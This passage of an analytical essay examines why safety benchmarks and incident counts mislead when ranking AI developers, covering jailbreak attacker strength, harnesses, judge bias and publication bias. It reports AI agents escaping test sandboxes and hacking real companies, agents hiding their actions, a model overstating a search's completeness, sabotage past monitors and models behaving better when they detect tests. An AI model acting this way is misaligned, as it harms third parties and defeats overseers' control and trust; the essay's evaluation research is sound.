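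Test questions can also be fitted to one company's rules. For its main test of resistance to harmful requests, OpenAI chose 60 questions in areas that its own policies prohibit. A model from another company could fail such a question by giving an answer that its developer allows. OpenAI put each question in roughly 20 disguises. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests phrased as questions about the past, while o3 failed mostly on encoded text and a few translations. Each family's score therefore depends on how many disguises of each kind the test includes. A tester who knew only o3's weaknesses would have had little reason to include questions about the past.

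### Attackers weaker or stronger than the target

Even if testers develop attacks separately for each model, the same attacker may be a serious threat to one model and hardly any to another. Panfilov and colleagues measured this by having language models attack each other. The attacking model wrote a request, received a rating of the target's response and tried again, up to 25 times. They tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 27 models, on 50 harmful goals with two attack methods. Since most models refuse to take part in attacks, the researchers first removed the safety training of the 22 open models that served as attackers.

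They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its own score. The success of the best attack on each target fell slowly as the target's score rose toward the strongest attacker's, about 0.62, and quickly above it.

Panfilov and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula. Let a be the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t the target's, and let logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The capability gap is

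δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and for each target they fit the line

logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

Here b reflects how well the target resists an equally capable attacker, and k reflects how quickly the attacker's success rate rises with its capability advantage. On the median line, k is 1.5 and b is −0.7, which gives the following success rates.

| Target's score | Attacker scores 0.4 | Attacker scores 0.6 | Attacker scores 0.8 |
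|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 63% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 33% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 10% | 33% |

(The last column is an extrapolation, because no attacker in the study scored as high as 0.8.)

A tester who uses the 0.6 attacker on all three targets will report that the most capable target fails on only 10% of goals. That is a fair estimate of the danger from attackers of that level, but a stronger attacker would succeed about three times as often. As more capable open models appear, people can use them to attack systems already in use, so a low score from an old test may become misleading even if the target hasn't changed.

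Under the formula, if k is the same for all targets, replacing one common attacker with another changes the size of the gaps between targets but not their order, whereas using a different attacker for each target can reverse the order. Suppose a much-studied model with a score of 0.8 is tested with the 0.8 attacker, and a little-studied model with a score of 0.6 is tested with the 0.4 attacker. Their measured success rates are 33% and 13%, so the much-studied model looks more than twice as vulnerable, even though it is the safer of the two in every column of the table, where both are tested with the same attacker.

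This model simplifies real differences between families. Three early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the general trend. The newer Llama 3 models were also harder to break than Qwen2.5 models at the same capability gap, which suggests stronger safety training. Because developers train their models so differently, Panfilov and colleagues focus on trends within families and urge caution in comparing families. Human attackers may also do better than the formula predicts, because they can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier goal.

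In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) present a testing tool for organisations that have no ready-made safety test in their language or field. One model, the auditor, plays a user who probes the target for several turns, and another judges the conversation. They tried Qwen3.5 models of various sizes in all three roles, on eight Norwegian scenarios. The choice of target had the largest effect on scores, with a partial η² of 0.52 (a factor's share of the variation after allowing for the other factors). The figure was 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, but the study was too small to say which of those two mattered more.

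When Gautam and colleagues added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the auditor's share rose to 0.39. As an auditor, GPT-5 lowered the scores of all the safety-trained targets to nearly the same level. We would expect this from the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, which is flat at both ends, so a weak attacker makes all models look safe and a very strong one makes them all look unsafe. Gautam and colleagues therefore advise testers to match the auditor to the capability of the targets. This is difficult when the families differ widely in capability, because one auditor may not suit them all.

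### Harnesses built for one family

Many developers have already found prompts, tools and settings that suit the popular model families. A tester evaluating a little-studied family will probably reuse a harness built for another one, which will usually make the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

Small mismatches add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets the format wrong in 5% of its tool calls (commands to outside software, such as a search or a file operation) and cannot recover. It will complete at most 36% of tasks that need 20 calls, however capable it is, because 0.95²⁰ is 0.36.

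A better harness for one model can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A completes 60% of dangerous tasks with a standard harness and 90% with one its developer built for it, while model B completes 80% with the standard harness. B ranks as more dangerous than A if both use the standard harness, but as less dangerous if only A switches to its developer's harness.

Either harness can be the right choice, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The standard harness shows what models do under the same conditions. For a dangerous capability, it is often more important to know what a skilled attacker could achieve with the best tools available. Ranking families on that basis requires a good harness for each one, because comparing one family on its best harness with another on a generic one measures differences in harness engineering as well as differences between the models.

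Both companies raised this problem in the 2025 exercise. OpenAI wrote that differences in access and "deep familiarity with our own models" made a fair comparison difficult, and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave similar reasons for reporting broad impressions instead of precise comparisons. Anthropic could not use some of its tests because they require a model's private reasoning text, which it did not have for OpenAI's models. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the interface o3-pro required. Neither company measured how much familiarity with its own models affected test scores.

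Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests with a text-only harness "built and optimized for Claude models". The models had to write their tool calls as specially marked text in the conversation instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations, and in a somewhat larger share of those that involved tools. Most often, the model wrote that it was using a tool but ended its turn before making the call.

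These errors can also make a model look less safe. If a model claims something about a tool call that never happened, a judge looking for deception could mistake the claim for a lie. Bowman and colleagues say the errors complicate their tests of deception and self-preservation, which rely heavily on tools, but they do not think the results on flattery or help with harmful requests are substantially affected. That seems reasonable, since a model can flatter a user or give dangerous advice without using a tool.

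The harness had a much larger effect on Bowman and colleagues' test of sabotage. Models had to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. Here Anthropic did use OpenAI's own tool mechanism, but its software discarded the models' hidden reasoning after each turn, which could especially hurt o3 and o4-mini because they reason at every turn. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage far more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well the models could work with Anthropic's tools, so it is weak evidence that Claude is the more dangerous family.

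To separate skill at sabotage from general competence, they also divided each model's success rate on the harmful tasks by its rate on the ordinary ones. On this measure, o3 was worse at sabotage than its general competence would suggest and o4-mini was better. The ratio cancels out the harness's effect only if the harness lowers both rates by the same proportion, for example by spoiling 30% of attempts at each kind of task. It will be too low if the harmful task requires more tool calls, or more planning across turns, than the ordinary one.

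The two companies ran the same Claude models with different settings. In its main audit, Anthropic tested them without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before answering, while OpenAI usually switched reasoning on. The setting affected the results in ways that were hard to predict. In OpenAI's tests of scheming, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. In another OpenAI test, where the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with it. Someone who knows a family well can choose the setting that best fits the question, but an outsider may use the default.

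### Judges that err more on one family

A judge makes two kinds of error. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful responses that it correctly counts as failures. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as failures. If a model's true failure probability on a single attempt is α, the expected attack success rate is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

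The first term counts the real failures that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for models A and B, the expected difference between their scores is (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B). The judge's errors then shrink the gap but don't change the order, as long as TPR is greater than FPR. If the rates differ between the models, the order can also be wrong.

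In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have an α of 0.5, but their expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's error rates differ between them. On the first system, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. On the second, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 0.60. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both systems, so a tester who checked only that would not have noticed the problem.

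False alarms matter more as models become safer, because nearly all of their responses are then harmless. Take two models with a true failure rate of 2% and a judge that catches 90% of the failures of each. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses from one model and 5% of those from the other, their expected scores are 2.8% and 6.7%. The second model looks more than twice as risky only because the judge's false alarm rate is four percentage points higher for it. Sampling more responses also makes at least one false alarm more likely. If false alarms are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 100 responses from a perfectly safe model 63% of the time.

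A judge may make more errors on one family because that family refuses in an unusual way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but rarely made such errors on other models. They also cite evidence that language models prefer their own output when judging, and that attack success rates vary with response length, perhaps because judges make different errors on long and short text.

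OpenAI found a similar problem with its automatic grader in 2025. On the test with 60 prohibited questions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. When staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on the two Claude models. These mistakes typically happened when a model steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly.

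In one example, a landlord asks how to turn away certain groups of tenants without appearing to discriminate. Sonnet 4 refused to help and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained that they must apply to everyone, but the grader counted this as a failure. OpenAI does not say whether it had developed the grader on its own models, so we cannot tell if that caused the difference. But without the extra effort of reading the responses, the Claude models would have kept the worse score. After the same review, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly less robust than the reasoning models, so grading errors did not explain the whole ranking.

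Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 as the judge in its main audit, which could have favoured Claude. It withheld the name of the model being scored, although a few models identified themselves in their responses. Hiding the name stops the judge from scoring by name, but the judge could still give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own.

Judge quality is also part of evaluation effort. Gautam and colleagues compared judges of several sizes with GPT-5 on the same conversations. Of the cases GPT-5 considered severe, the smallest judge, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, rated 44% as minor or harmless. Two larger Qwen judges did so in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 itself did so in about 4% when it judged the conversations again. GPT-5 can also be wrong, but a tester who uses a very small judge to save money will probably miss many severe failures. If the tester uses the small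 judge only for less important families, those families will look safer.

Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between capable judges is about the general level of the scores, so it largely cancels when testers compare one model with another. The formula supports this if the judge makes the same errors on both models. However, all the targets in that part of their study were Qwen3.5 models, half of them modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The result gives little reason to expect judge errors to cancel between, for example, Qwen and Claude, which may refuse and comply in different ways.

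### Different scenarios, different gaps

In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues compared two families, Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3, on four sets of Norwegian scenarios and three sets of English ones. They ran each scenario ten times on each model, with five turns per conversation and the same judge throughout. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer behavior.

| Model size and scenarios | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 3 | Gap |
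|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, Norwegian | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 billion parameters, English | 68 | 8 | 60 |
| 27 billion parameters, Norwegian | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| 27 billion parameters, English | 84 | 22 | 62 |

A tester who used only the Norwegian scenarios would conclude that the small Gemma and Qwen models are about equally unsafe, while one who used only the English scenarios would conclude that the Qwen model is far safer. The number of runs per scenario is the same in both languages. On the Norwegian set that concerns language, the Gemma model scored slightly higher than the Qwen model (19 against 15), but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

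The sets differ in subject as well as language. One of the English sets tests whether a model follows the instructions of the business that deploys it, and Gemma did especially badly on it. But the contrast also appears on health scenarios, where the small Qwen model led by 6 points in Norwegian and 46 in English.

Gautam and colleagues warn that using a different judge would also change these scores, though they did not test by how much. They caution that their results do not justify claims about which family is safer. The only judge in this comparison was a Qwen3.5 model, so some of Qwen's lead may come from the judge scoring responses like its own more highly.

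## Counts of published failures and reported incidents

People compare AI developers by counting the failures reported in research papers, news stories and company announcements. Nobody knows how many attempts each model received in producing these failures, as a tester running a benchmark would. The totals depend on how often each model fails and how likely each failure is to be reported.

### From a failure to an entry

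Before a failure adds to a count, it has to occur, and someone has to notice it, trace it to a model and report it. Then a journal, a newspaper or a database has to publish the report. If N failures occur, the expected number of entries is

N × P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(reported) × P(published),

where each probability assumes that the failure got through the steps before it.

Differences at these four steps multiply, so if one family's failures are twice as likely as another's to get through each step, it will have 16 times as many entries for the same number of failures. The record can also rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose developer A's models break into 10 outside computer systems in a year and developer B's into 30. A notices 80% of its cases and reports 90% of those, while B notices 20% and reports half. Even if every other step always succeeds, the record will contain about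 seven break-ins by A's models and three by B's.

A product with more users has more failures and more people to notice them, but many failures are visible only to the developer. Strauss, Moure and colleagues point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that only developers hold the logs of users' conversations and the internal reports of safety incidents. Developers also have commercial reasons to play problems down.

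A failure is easiest to trace to a model when the product has a famous name. Someone who gets dangerous advice from ChatGPT knows where it came from, but a customer of an online shop may not know that its chatbot runs on Llama or Qwen. Anyone can download open-weight models like these and run them on their own computers, where the original developer keeps no log. Failures of open models are therefore more likely to go unattributed. ChatGPT came first in the count of 346 incidents from 2025, but no AI system was named in most of them.

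A model's fame probably also makes its failures more likely to be published, since more readers are interested in ChatGPT than in a model they have never heard of. The developer may be the only one who knows about a failure, so whether anyone reports it often depends on how open the developer is.

### Which models researchers study

When researchers choose which models to study, they largely determine which families can appear in a count of the flaws they find. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, maintains a database of 985 weaknesses taken from research papers, each with a list of "affected models". The database does not rank developers, but a reader could easily do so by counting entries.

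Of the ten newest entries in September 2026, seven list a Qwen model, five a GPT model, three a Llama model, three a Gemini model and two a Claude model. Ten entries are a small sample, but by this count Qwen would look more than three times as flawed as Claude.

The entries do not support that conclusion. One concerns software that serves several customers from the same processors and could leak data between them. The researchers ran Qwen and OPT, an older open model from Meta, on this software, so both are listed as affected, although the weakness is in the software. Another entry concerns AI agents that keep traces of a memory after someone deletes it. Four of the seven Qwen entries list only open models, so the researchers probably did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini.

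Researchers have good reasons to choose open models. Some experiments require access to a model's internal calculations or the ability to retrain it, as when Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models to use them as attackers. Small open models are also cheap to run thousands of times on a university's own machines. Researchers can keep using a model they have downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can suspend the account of a researcher who keeps sending harmful requests. Old versions of open models also stay available, so researchers can compare new results with earlier papers on the same model.

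That may explain why Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, is still one of the eight "popular models" in Promptfoo's database. Four of the others are GPT models, two are newer Llama models and one is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Promptfoo does not explain how it defines popularity. A family with more versions also gives researchers more chances to include one. Promptfoo's full list of models contains over 100 labels for Qwen models and fewer than 50 for Claude, although some are duplicates.

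No study appears to count safety papers by the model family they test. Strauss and colleagues analysed 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies and six universities, but they classified them by the authors' employers, not by the models examined. The universities took part in 795 of these papers and the companies in 383. A company's own researchers can study its closed models in ways that outsiders cannot, so its publication policy also affects how many flaws in those models become known.

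Open weights therefore tend to raise a family's count of published flaws and lower its count of reported incidents. If Qwen ranks high on published flaws and ChatGPT ranks high on reported incidents, neither ranking is necessarily a good guide to which is more dangerous.

### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, one of the two best-known collections of AI incidents, groups reports about the same event under one incident number, and readers can submit further reports. Its entry for the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face contains 12 reports. When outside researchers published a reconstruction of the attack in September, the editors added it to the existing entry. Heavy coverage of an event therefore increases the number of reports but not the number of incidents.

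Counting by model is harder because the same entry lists more than models among the systems allegedly involved. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release OpenAI model, along with ExploitGym (the test the agents were taking) and Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Counting every listed system therefore gives a different total from counting only the models.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news sources and uses AI to summarise them. The OECD acknowledges that the press probably reports only some of the incidents that occur. The monitor misses any incident that no journalist covers and may count a widely covered one twice.

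A break-in by a Meta model seems to have been entered twice on the same day in August 2026. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) apparently describes the same event and says that no damage occurred. By contrast, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers break-ins at three organisations in one entry. Counting these entries would therefore give Meta two cases instead of one, and Anthropic one instead of three.

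The Anthropic entry is dated 1 September, although the break-ins took place between April and July and Anthropic announced them on 30 July. The entry's summary also mentions the changes Anthropic made afterwards, so it was probably added because of news about those changes. A graph of entries over time would show when the press wrote about AI incidents, which can be months after they happened.

Computer security experts met these problems earlier, when analysts ranked software companies by the number of known flaws in their products. In a 2013 talk, *Buying Into the Bias*, Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who each worked on a large database of such flaws, argued that the counts depend on which products researchers examine, which flaws researchers and companies publish, and how each database groups flaws into entries. One database may record five related flaws as five entries, and another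 may record them as one. A company that publishes the flaws its own staff find will have a higher count than one that repairs them quietly, even if the second company's software is worse.

### The disclosures of 2026

Several announcements between July and September 2026 show these steps in practice. In each case, a developer or its contractor was testing how well an AI model could hack, and the model broke into a real company's systems.

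In the first case, OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises in an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents found a previously unknown flaw in software inside that environment and used it to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material to help them solve the exercises.

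Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Tracing the attack to OpenAI's models therefore required records from both companies. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

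OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious scanning to a hacking exercise and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the software they later used to get out. Staff took the software offline, but the exercises resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, but that would have required the people who saw them to treat them as incidents.

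OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into a total of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

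Irregular, an outside firm that ran these exercises for Anthropic, had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic notified it on 27 July. Irregular told all the affected AI companies in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), but the companies went public at different times. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its case in early August, after The Information had reported it. Google confirmed on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

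By then, Anthropic had found a fourth case. While preparing records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that its first review had missed a set of test sessions. One of these contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports. The Japanese news site Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), adds that Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other case at least as serious.

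| Developer | When the break-ins happened | What prompted the search or discovery | Records reviewed | How the public learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | No figure in its public statement | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | OpenAI's announcement | 141,006 runs | Anthropic's announcement, 30 July |
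| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Preparing records for METR | About 481 million in the extended search | Anthropic's announcement, 9 September |
| Meta | Not reported | Apparently a notice from Irregular | No figure reported | A press report, early August |
| Google | May | A notice from Irregular | No figure reported | A press report, 18 September |

On 20 July, the public record contained none of the break-ins by Claude. By 9 September it contained four, all of which had happened before Anthropic started to search. The increase came entirely from that search, which Anthropic began because another company had disclosed its own failure. The increase therefore can't show whether Claude had become more dangerous in those seven weeks.

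The extended search covered roughly 3,400 times as many records as the original one but found no more serious cases. Anthropic had started with the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, so most of the remaining records probably had little chance of containing a break-in. When testers search the most promising places first, the number of findings can level off long before they stop searching. This gives some reason to believe that Anthropic's count of serious cases is nearly complete.

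The number of cases found depends on the quality of the search as well as its size. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic says that because it was in a hurry to publish, it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records for the first review and trusted Claude's statement that the search was complete. A company with a poorer search tool would have found fewer cases and would have looked safer on a simple count.

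### Publicity and drug side effects

Drug regulators have long known that publicity increases reporting. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects to them, and the number of reports often rises after a warning or a news story, even if use of the drug has not increased. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described an extreme case from New Zealand in *Thyroxine* (2009). A manufacturer had changed the inactive ingredients of its thyroid tablets but not the active one. The regulator had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, but it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, amid intense media coverage.

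Some patients may have reacted badly to the new tablets. But many of the reported symptoms, such as tiredness and headaches, are common in people who take no medicine, and the coverage encouraged patients to blame the tablets. Comparing this medicine with a rival by number of reports would have greatly exaggerated its danger.

Anthropic's search uncovered break-ins that had really happened, whereas publicity about a medicine can also prompt reports of harm that the medicine did not cause. Reports from the public about AI products are more like the reports about medicines. After a widely covered story about a chatbot and self-harm, for example, users may report disturbing conversations they would previously have ignored, and may also blame the chatbot for problems with other causes. Both effects are likely to be strongest for the product in the news.

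### Why the disclosures do not rank the developers

When Google's cases became public, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench". Anthropic has four cases, Google three, and Meta and OpenAI one each, but there are several reasons not to treat these counts as a benchmark.

Irregular's mistake gave models from at least three developers an open connection. The number of break-ins depended partly on how many exercises each developer had Irregular run while the connection was open. None of the reports gives the number of exercises for any developer. A developer that never hired Irregular could not have a case of this kind, however recklessly its models behaved.

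The developers also divide events into cases differently. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had used login details exposed on the internet to enter accounts on other services. There were four such accounts in the Hugging Face incident and a few more in other tests. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that in two of the three cases, Gemini similarly entered the companies' systems using login details it found in public files. Journalists counted these as separate hacks. If they had counted each OpenAI account the same way, OpenAI's total would have been at least five, more than Anthropic's.

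Ranking the incidents by severity gives yet another result. Claude reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open, then used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents broke out through a previously unknown flaw and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. This shows that OpenAI's models were capable of a more sophisticated attack in that setting, but not that Claude would have been incapable of one, because Claude did not need to break out.

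Even within a single family, the cases are poor evidence for ranking models. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that it had probably reached a real company. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then dismissed the suspicion, and a newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The three models also worked on different exercises, with different clues that the targets were real.

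Press reports can also introduce errors. The Irish Times places Irregular at the centre of the Hugging Face breach, and ETV Bharat also links OpenAI's disclosure to tests by Irregular. But OpenAI's report describes an internal evaluation in its own research environment. A database that relied on the press reports would attribute OpenAI's failure to a shared contractor and might treat it as the same kind of event as the others.

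### When openness counts against a developer

Anthropic published an account of what each Claude model did and how it reasoned. This allowed ETV Bharat to write that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop when it realised it was accessing real companies. That is wrong for one of the three Claude models. The claim about Gemini rests on a much less detailed statement from Google. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what its model had done after reaching the internet, so journalists could not make an equally damaging comparison with Meta's model.

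OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, both independent research groups, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. They produced 91 pages. According to CNA, the investigation found that about 700 agents had acted together and often tried to hide what they had done. If OpenAI had kept the investigators out, the public would probably know much less about this behaviour, but OpenAI's models would not have been any safer.

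A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results adds to its own count of failures, while a developer that does neither looks safer than it is. If customers and regulators rely on these counts, they give every developer a reason to search less and disclose less. Google said it did not announce its three cases because the models had done no damage. CNA reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and that the company did not disclose the incident until Reuters had written about it. Both companies decided which failures to announce, and a company that announces only the most serious ones will have a lower count than if it announced them all.

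One reply is that people can hold silence against a company, as some indices already do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers points for what they disclose, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, includes information sharing in its grades. There is also a good argument for drawing conclusions from silence. A developer that had searched carefully and found nothing would want to announce it, so a silent developer has probably either found something or not searched. Google, for example, was silent in August when it already knew of three break-ins.

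The argument works less well for a developer that has chosen not to search. It has no findings to hide, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from one that has searched and kept quiet. If an index penalises both equally, the developer that has not searched has no reason to start. If it penalises only companies caught withholding findings, the safest strategy is not to search. Adding a penalty for silence to a risk score also mixes openness with risk, though a company's openness does not determine how safe its model is. Reporting openness separately is more informative.

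An index could give credit for searching records if the developer says how many it examined and how. Even finding nothing would then be useful. If a developer found no break-ins in 141,006 independent test runs, and its search would have caught any that occurred, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 47,000. We can't infer such a limit from a report of no incidents alone. A search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's missed case shows, so an outside reviewer would have to check that the search would have caught them.

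A legal duty to disclose would reduce some of these differences. A letter about the Meta case from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) in August 2026 called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of the most advanced models. Disclosure obligations would mainly affect whether companies report the failures they know about. They would not have revealed Anthropic's first three cases before 23 July, because Anthropic, Irregular and at least two of the three organisations did not know about them. A company could still keep its count low by not examining its test records, unless the law also required it to do so.

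## How study changes a model, and how suspected risk attracts study

In most of the examples so far, more testing raised a model's risk score. Over months or years, testing can also lower the score, because developers fix the flaws that testers report and sometimes train on the tests. Testers also tend to choose models they already suspect are dangerous. Comparing effort with scores across model families therefore mixes all these effects together.

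### Repairs after testing

When testers report a flaw, the developer can train the next version to resist it or add a filter around the current one. The UK AI Security Institute, which works with developers in this way, attributes recent progress against biological misuse partly to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. The Institute compared two systems released six months apart. A publicly known attack broke the first, while the second required a new one. The two systems may come from different developers, so repairs may not explain the whole difference.

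Developers can even repair a flaw before testers publish their results. In July 2025, the testing company Giskard held back the jailbreak results of its *Phare LLM Benchmark* for a few days to give developers notice. If a developer fixes a flaw during such a period, the published score will overstate the risk users then face. Developers also follow up on flaws internally. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI often turns a newly discovered failure into a fixed set of test tasks, which it then runs on later models.

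But publication doesn't guarantee a repair. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports Giskard's results for well-documented attacks from open research and other known sources. All the Anthropic models resisted more than 75% of the time. All the Google models except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted less than 50% of the time, and some only 27%. (Google DeepMind helps fund the benchmark, so a bias against Google seems unlikely.)

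Some old attacks still worked in 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used parts available on public forums, and every weakness belonged to a class with known defences. A developer can therefore benefit from attacks found on its competitors' models only if it acts on them.

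Repairs may also be narrow. Gemini 3 Pro did well on Giskard's jailbreak test, unlike Google's other models. Yet it complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak, when Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful causes such as radicalisation in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The latest GPT and Claude models complied with almost none on extreme topics. The retest cannot show whether earlier findings caused the improvement in GPT and Claude, but Gemini's results show that a good score on one much-studied risk is weak evidence about another. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found it much easier to break safeguards outside biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

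### Training on public tests

A developer can also lower a model's risk score by training on the test. If the model learns to refuse the test's published requests but not similar ones, the score falls more than the risk does. This can happen by accident, because training sets and tests often draw on the same public collections of harmful requests.

*PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in a more psychologically informed way, reports that 37 of the 440 basic requests in a test called SORRY-Bench were also in its training data. It removes them before scoring. Suppose they had stayed in, and that before training a model complied with 20% of those 37 requests and 20% of the rest. If it learned to refuse only those 37, its score would fall to about 18.3%, but its response to new requests would not change. An overlap of that size would rarely reverse a ranking. The effect could be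 much larger if the model also learned to recognise the style of the test.

*GuardNet* (2026) gives a more extreme example involving guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model. One widely used guard model had a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts that were new to all the guard models in the comparison, it caught none of the harmful ones and scored 0.000. Memorisation may not explain the entire fall, because the developer built this guard model to detect prompt injection, whereas the second test consists mostly of direct requests.

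A similar problem affects *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which compares guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The guard models did worse on the new prompts, which is consistent with severe overfitting to the public tests. But the new prompts would probably be harder even for a guard model that had never seen either set, because they disguise the harm in a professional context, while the published prompts are openly harmful.

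Neither study measures how much training on public tests has lowered the scores of the main model families. The bias would vary between families because developers train on different data. Giskard reduces the problem by keeping most of its test private. According to Giskard's *Methodology*, the jailbreak part has about 3,600 private samples and 1,000 public ones.

### Models that recognise a test

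A model can behave differently in a test even if it has never seen that test. It may detect signs of a test, such as invented data, inconsistent replies from a simulated tool or an obstacle that looks like a deliberate temptation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better as a result, the test will understate its risk.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with various introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and with 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful whenever a prompt suggested that the answer mattered, so the result is weak evidence that they behave better only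 for tests.

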